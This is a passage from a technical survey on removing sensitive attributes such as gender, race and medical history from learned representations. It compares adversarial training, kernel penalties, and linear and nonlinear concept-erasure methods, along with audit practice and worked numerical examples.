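1. Freeze the encoder and compute the exact output that others will receive. As the hospital example shows, a result for one representation doesn't carry over to another from the same model.
2. Train several attackers from scratch, including linear ones and neural networks of different sizes, with several random starts for each.
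3. Choose the strongest attacker on validation data, then measure its accuracy and log loss on test data from people who appear in neither the training nor the validation data.
4. Compare the result with the best guess possible without the representation. Attacks on an encoder trained without an adversary show how much the adversary achieved.
5. Report the strongest attacker's result, not the average.

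The separate validation data matter because picking the best of many test scores exaggerates leakage. On 2,500 balanced test records, an attacker with no information has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, with a standard error of 1 point. The best of 20 such attackers would score about 52 per cent on average if their errors were independent.

The baseline must also account for the task label. Suppose 80 per cent of positive tweets come from men and 80 per cent of negative ones from women. Any representation that reveals the sentiment then lets an attacker guess gender with 80 per cent accuracy, even if it contains nothing else about gender. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this in their experiments with unbalanced data by training and testing the attacker on balanced data.

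Testing on new people can change the result considerably. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeated the gender and age experiments. The data for those experiments came from only 436 Twitter users. On tweets by people who were not in the training data, the attackers reached 53.7 per cent for gender and 53.5 for age, which is above chance but lower than the original 58.5 and 57.3.

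On other collections of tweets, blogs and hotel reviews, the same attackers mostly scored close to 50 per cent, as did attackers trained on an encoder that had no adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned correlations specific to the original sample, and that the 2018 experiment hadn't established a bias that would affect new data. This is a fair objection to the gender and age results, but they didn't retest race. Their study also shows only that those attackers didn't transfer. Someone with labelled examples from the new population could train another attacker, which might succeed.

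### What success and failure prove

A successful attack on unseen data, measured against the right baseline, proves that the representation contains information about the attribute, but not that the predictor uses it. Kumar and colleagues therefore test the predictor on people for whom the usual link between attribute and label is reversed, and compare its accuracy with that of a predictor known not to use the attribute. On two tweet tasks like those of Elazar and Goldberg, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the predictor's reliance on gender or race by this measure.

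A failed attack does not prove that the attribute is absent, because the attacker may be too weak or poorly trained, as Subramanian and colleagues point out. In one experiment on artificial data, Gitiaux and Rangwala measured a demographic parity gap of 0.05 with the training adversary and 0.79 with a new network, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gitiaux and Rangwala also prove that in some cases no attacker can find the leak from a limited sample. Suppose an encoder has a million equally common outputs. Everyone with the same output belongs to the same group, and a separate coin toss for each output decides which group that is. The representation then determines the group. But an attacker trained on 10,000 people has seen at most 1 per cent of the outputs and can only guess the group for the rest, so its accuracy is about 50.5 per cent. Real attributes aren't assigned by coin toss, but an encoder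 that gives almost everyone a different output makes such cases possible.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the representation, so that an attacker can learn about one person's output from similar ones. The best possible audit then has an expected error of at most

2 × exp(L²/2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where L is the greatest length of a representation before the noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group, the limit is 0.07 if L equals σ. If L is three times σ, it is 3.6, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee therefore requires a lot of noise or a very large sample.

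An attacker's failure tells us more about what other attackers could recover when the attacker is linear. Logistic regression has a bowl-shaped log loss, so training can reliably find the best weights. If the trained model does no better than a blind guess on a large enough sample, no other linear attacker can achieve a meaningfully lower log loss, but a non-linear one might still succeed.

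## Can information be removed without training an adversary?

An adversary estimates how much information about the sensitive attribute remains in a representation, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the adversary is trained. Some methods replace the adversary with a penalty calculated directly from the data. Others leave the encoder unchanged and alter its output, sometimes with a single calculation.

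### Comparing two groups with a kernel

A representation that contains nothing about a yes-or-no attribute has the same distribution in both groups. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures any difference by comparing pairs of people. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two representations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = e^(−γ‖a − b‖²),

which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is then

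MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k across the groups).

Suppose everyone in group 0 has the representation 0, while half of group 1 has −1 and the other half has 1. With γ = 1, the three averages are 1, 0.509 and 0.368, so MMD² is 0.77. The groups have the same average representation, but MMD² is above zero because group 1 is more spread out. With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

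In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) used this discrepancy as a penalty when training a variational autoencoder. The decoder receives the sensitive attribute along with the representation, so storing the attribute in the representation does little to improve reconstruction. The representation can still contain some information about the attribute, particularly when the attribute is correlated with the label to be predicted, and the penalty is meant to remove that information.

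The kernel's width has to suit the data. With γ = 0.01 instead of 1, MMD² in the example drops from 0.77 to 0.0003, and the penalty would hardly affect training. Unlike an adversary, a fixed kernel can't learn which differences matter. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) objects that the method does not extend easily to attributes that are continuous or have more than two values. The objection is fair for continuous attributes such as age in years, but for attributes with several categories, Louizos and colleagues had already suggested comparing each group with the whole population.

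### An upper bound on the information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, argued that an adversary is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. They minimise an upper bound on the mutual information between the representation R and the attribute S. With X for the input, the bound is

I(R; S) ≤ I(R; X) + (decoder's loss) − H(X|S).

The first term is all the information the representation retains about the input. The decoder's loss is its average log loss when it rebuilds X from R and S together. The last term depends only on the data, so it does not affect training.

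Suppose the input X is two independent fair coin tosses, a sensitive one, S, and a harmless one. The table gives amounts of information in bits, where one bit is the information in one fair toss. H(X|S), the information left in X once S is known, is 1 bit.

| What the encoder keeps | I(R; X) | Decoder's loss | Bound on I(R; S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tosses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The harmless toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
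| The sensitive toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping either toss adds a bit to the first term. Keeping the harmless toss also removes a bit from the second term, but keeping the sensitive one does not, because the decoder receives it anyway. Keeping neither toss scores as well as keeping only the harmless one, so the method still needs a task loss.

A badly trained decoder makes the leakage look larger than it is, whereas a badly trained adversary makes it look smaller. However, H(X|S) is unknown for real records, so the bound can guide training but can't show that the leakage is below a given level.

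Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the variational fair autoencoder and with the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues. The comparison used the Adult census data, where the sensitive attribute was sex, and German credit records for 1,000 people, where the sensitive attribute was age.

| Method | German: attacker | German: task | Adult: attacker | Adult: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
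| Always the most common answer | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 71.7% | 72.0% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 81.1% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 69.8% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

On Adult, Moyer and colleagues' method removed much more information about sex than the other two and was no less accurate. But the attacker still predicted sex with accuracy ten points above a blind guess. The results show that an adversary can do worse than a direct penalty, though two small data sets can't show that an adversary is unnecessary in general. The researchers suggest that training the adversary for longer might help.

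### Linear erasure

Someone who uses a large pretrained model often can't retrain it, but they can apply concept erasure to its frozen representations. The simplest versions of concept erasure aim only to stop linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
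2. Delete the direction that the classifier uses, so that its weighted sum is the same for everyone.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until it does no better than chance.

One round is usually not enough because the classifier's direction may not be the one along which the groups differ. If the group averages differ by (2, 1) and the classifier uses only the first number, setting that number to zero leaves a difference of (0, 1). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead removes the direction between the two averages. In tests on gender in word representations, this single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but the iterative method scored better on a test of stereotyped associations between words.

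R-LACE (Ravfogel et al., 2022) keeps the minimax game but restricts both players. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the game as one between a linear predictor and a linear transformation that can delete only a limited number of directions. This limit stops the transformation from winning by deleting everything.

*LEACE* (2023) solves the linear problem without a game. A representation gives linear classifiers no advantage exactly when the groups have the same average. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the representations:

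r(R) = R − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (R − μ).

Here μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the formula rescales the data so that all directions vary equally, uses P to extract the part along the direction in which the group averages now differ, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original data. Fitting the formula requires attribute labels, but applying it to new records does not. A variant for records with known labels shifts each group's average to the overall average.

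A two-dimensional example shows what this removes. The two groups are equally large.

| | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, everyone | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Group 1, first half | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Group 1, second half | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The group averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both are now (0, 0). Any weighted sum therefore has the same average in both groups. Since the log loss is convex, spreading group 1's scores around that average can only increase the loss. The best linear classifier gives everyone a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.693. But the square of the second number is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so a nonlinear classifier can use it to identify everyone's group.

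The guarantee covers the log loss and other bowl-shaped losses, but not accuracy. A linear rule that guesses "group 1" whenever the second number exceeds ½ is right 75 per cent of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because it minimises the log loss.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, compared linear and nonlinear attackers on celebrity photographs. They applied LEACE to the representations of four image encoders and tested 85 pairs, each combining a task with an attribute to hide. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that an attacker ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 means no information. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE. On new images, linear attackers scored between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

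### Nonlinear erasure

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) combines projection with the kernel comparison. Its method, LEOPARD, learns which directions to keep to minimize the MMD between the groups. The designer chooses how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the attribute better but discards more of the other information. LEOPARD works better when LEACE first removes the difference between the groups' averages.

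On tweets, LEOPARD cut an attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0 to 57.2 per cent by keeping 15 directions, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 75.8 to 70.2 per cent. Two older nonlinear methods did better on this data, with 53.7 per cent for race and 73.9 per cent for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's use of linear projections, which must delete many directions to remove an attribute that is encoded nonlinearly.

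Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It measures whether people with similar representations also tend to have similar attributes. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator repeats two steps:

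1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the sensitive attribute, while keeping the output closely related to the original representation and, if available, the task labels.
2. From that output, compute new features that preserve as much of the useful information as possible and are uncorrelated with the attribute. Use them as the next encoder's input.

On fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, Obliviator brought attackers close to chance, while the best rival method left them 12 to 14 points above it. The rivals included a method that fine-tunes the model against an adversary.

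The repetition matters because a single, deeper encoder left the information recoverable. Neural-network attackers did no better than chance on its representations, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, reached about 80 per cent. The networks had failed because they were hard to train on this data, which is one reason to audit with several kinds of attacker.

Akbari and colleagues also measured how much more erasing an attribute harms the task when the two are related. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite share among sad tweets, and erased information about race until attackers could predict it with only 55 per cent accuracy.

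| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss of sentiment accuracy to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. But some of the loss would remain even with a perfect estimate. On data with the 80 per cent skew, suppose a sentiment prediction is right with probability a and its errors are independent of race. Guessing race from that prediction then succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. To keep this below 55 per cent, a must be below about 58 per cent. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the attribute and the task label are identical, so a representation independent of one contains no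 information about the other.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, simplified the training. Their encoder turns a frozen representation into a code of 512 numbers, and their decoder rebuilds the representation from the code and the attribute. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(code, attribute).

As in the methods of Louizos and Moyer, the decoder receives the attribute, so the code doesn't have to contain it. Simai and colleagues proved that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, no other code computed from the representation and independent of the attribute can retain more information. The theorem assumes that the representation combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. It doesn't show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or makes the code independent of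 the attribute.

The table compares methods on BERT's representations of the short biographies in *Bias in Bios*. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has while hiding their gender. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54 per cent of the time.

| Method | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
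| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The conditional autoencoder did not use profession labels, yet it lost only about 6 points of profession accuracy, far less than the other methods. The LEOPARD figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger's own tests, which used a different and probably weaker attacker. Simai and colleagues ran the comparison with Obliviator themselves and report the best of five training runs for each method.

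Some dependence between the code and race remained. Simai and colleagues checked for it on two tweet data sets, using a test that gives a false alarm about once in 20 tries. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence in 20 tries. With 5,000, it did so 13 times on one data set and 10 times on the other. The remaining leakage is small, but it means the training had not met the theorem's conditions.

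### When the permitted task reveals the attribute

Erasing an attribute completely may be the wrong aim if the recipient is allowed to learn something related to it. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the study's 19,237 images, 88 per cent of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. Anyone allowed to learn the diagnosis therefore also learns a lot about whether the patient has a tube.

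He and colleagues distinguish this permitted inference from conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows the task label. Removing the attribute across the whole population can increase conditional leakage. Suppose a representation is a single score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. The score averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the others. A method that equalises the group averages might subtract the difference, 0.77, from the score of every patient with a tube.

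| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, before | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung, after | 1 | 0.23 |
| No collapsed lung, before | 0 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, after | 0 | −0.77 |

The group averages are now equal, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. The score also became worse at its permitted task of detecting collapsed lungs, because treated collapsed lungs now score almost the same as healthy ones.

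He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If the diagnosis and the tube are associated, a representation can't have equal group averages both overall and within each diagnosis unless it loses its linear signal for the diagnosis. They also observed the harmful effect in practice, when a published method for medical images that subtracts the overall group difference raised a neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original representations.

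Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the group averages within each diagnosis but leaves the overall difference in place. This is similar to choosing equalised odds over demographic parity. The table gives AUROC scores for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
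| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, scored within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

An attacker using only the diagnosis would score 0.886. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker without the diagnosis scored lower, so a standard audit would find no leakage beyond the permitted inference. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.771. Conditional LEACE leaked about the same amount within diagnoses and kept most of the linear classifier's accuracy, but neither version stopped nonlinear attackers.

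This is one medical example, and few of its images show a tube without a collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, the conditional version helped mainly when the task and the attribute were strongly associated. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage on the task did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

### Where an adversary still has an advantage

Erasure after training can only change features that a frozen encoder has already computed. If the sensitive attribute is closely mixed with useful information, removing the attribute also damages that information. An encoder that is still learning may find other features that are useful for the task. Training it against an adversary is one way to encourage this, though Louizos and colleagues showed that a kernel penalty can also be used during training.

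An adversary has the advantage of retaining what it learns from one batch to the next. A kernel penalty must estimate the difference between groups afresh from each batch, so it works best with large batches. Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384 representations, for which an exact table of pairwise similarities takes about a gigabyte of memory. Their approximation avoids this memory use but still requires passing the whole batch through the encoder. That is easy with a small network on stored representations but much harder when training a large image or language model.

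Images pose a further problem for a fixed kernel. A Gaussian kernel applied to pixels can rate two copies of a photograph as very different if one is shifted slightly, and may miss the faint outline of an erased surname. An adversary can learn to detect that outline. Comparing features from a pretrained encoder instead of pixels can make a fixed kernel more useful, as it did for the one-step image generators of Park and colleagues, but only if the features register the traces to be removed.

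Erasing an attribute from a representation also doesn't produce an edited text. Simai and colleagues tried to make a language model less toxic by repeatedly replacing its internal state with their decoder's output. Small reconstruction errors accumulated from word to word and made the text unusable. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Adding only the change that the decoder associated with lower toxicity to the original state gave fluent text with a perplexity of 3.8, but this steers the model without removing the information. For a private message that people still need to read, an adversary that identifies the revealing phrases, as in the work of Staab and colleagues, gives the rewriter more direct guidance.
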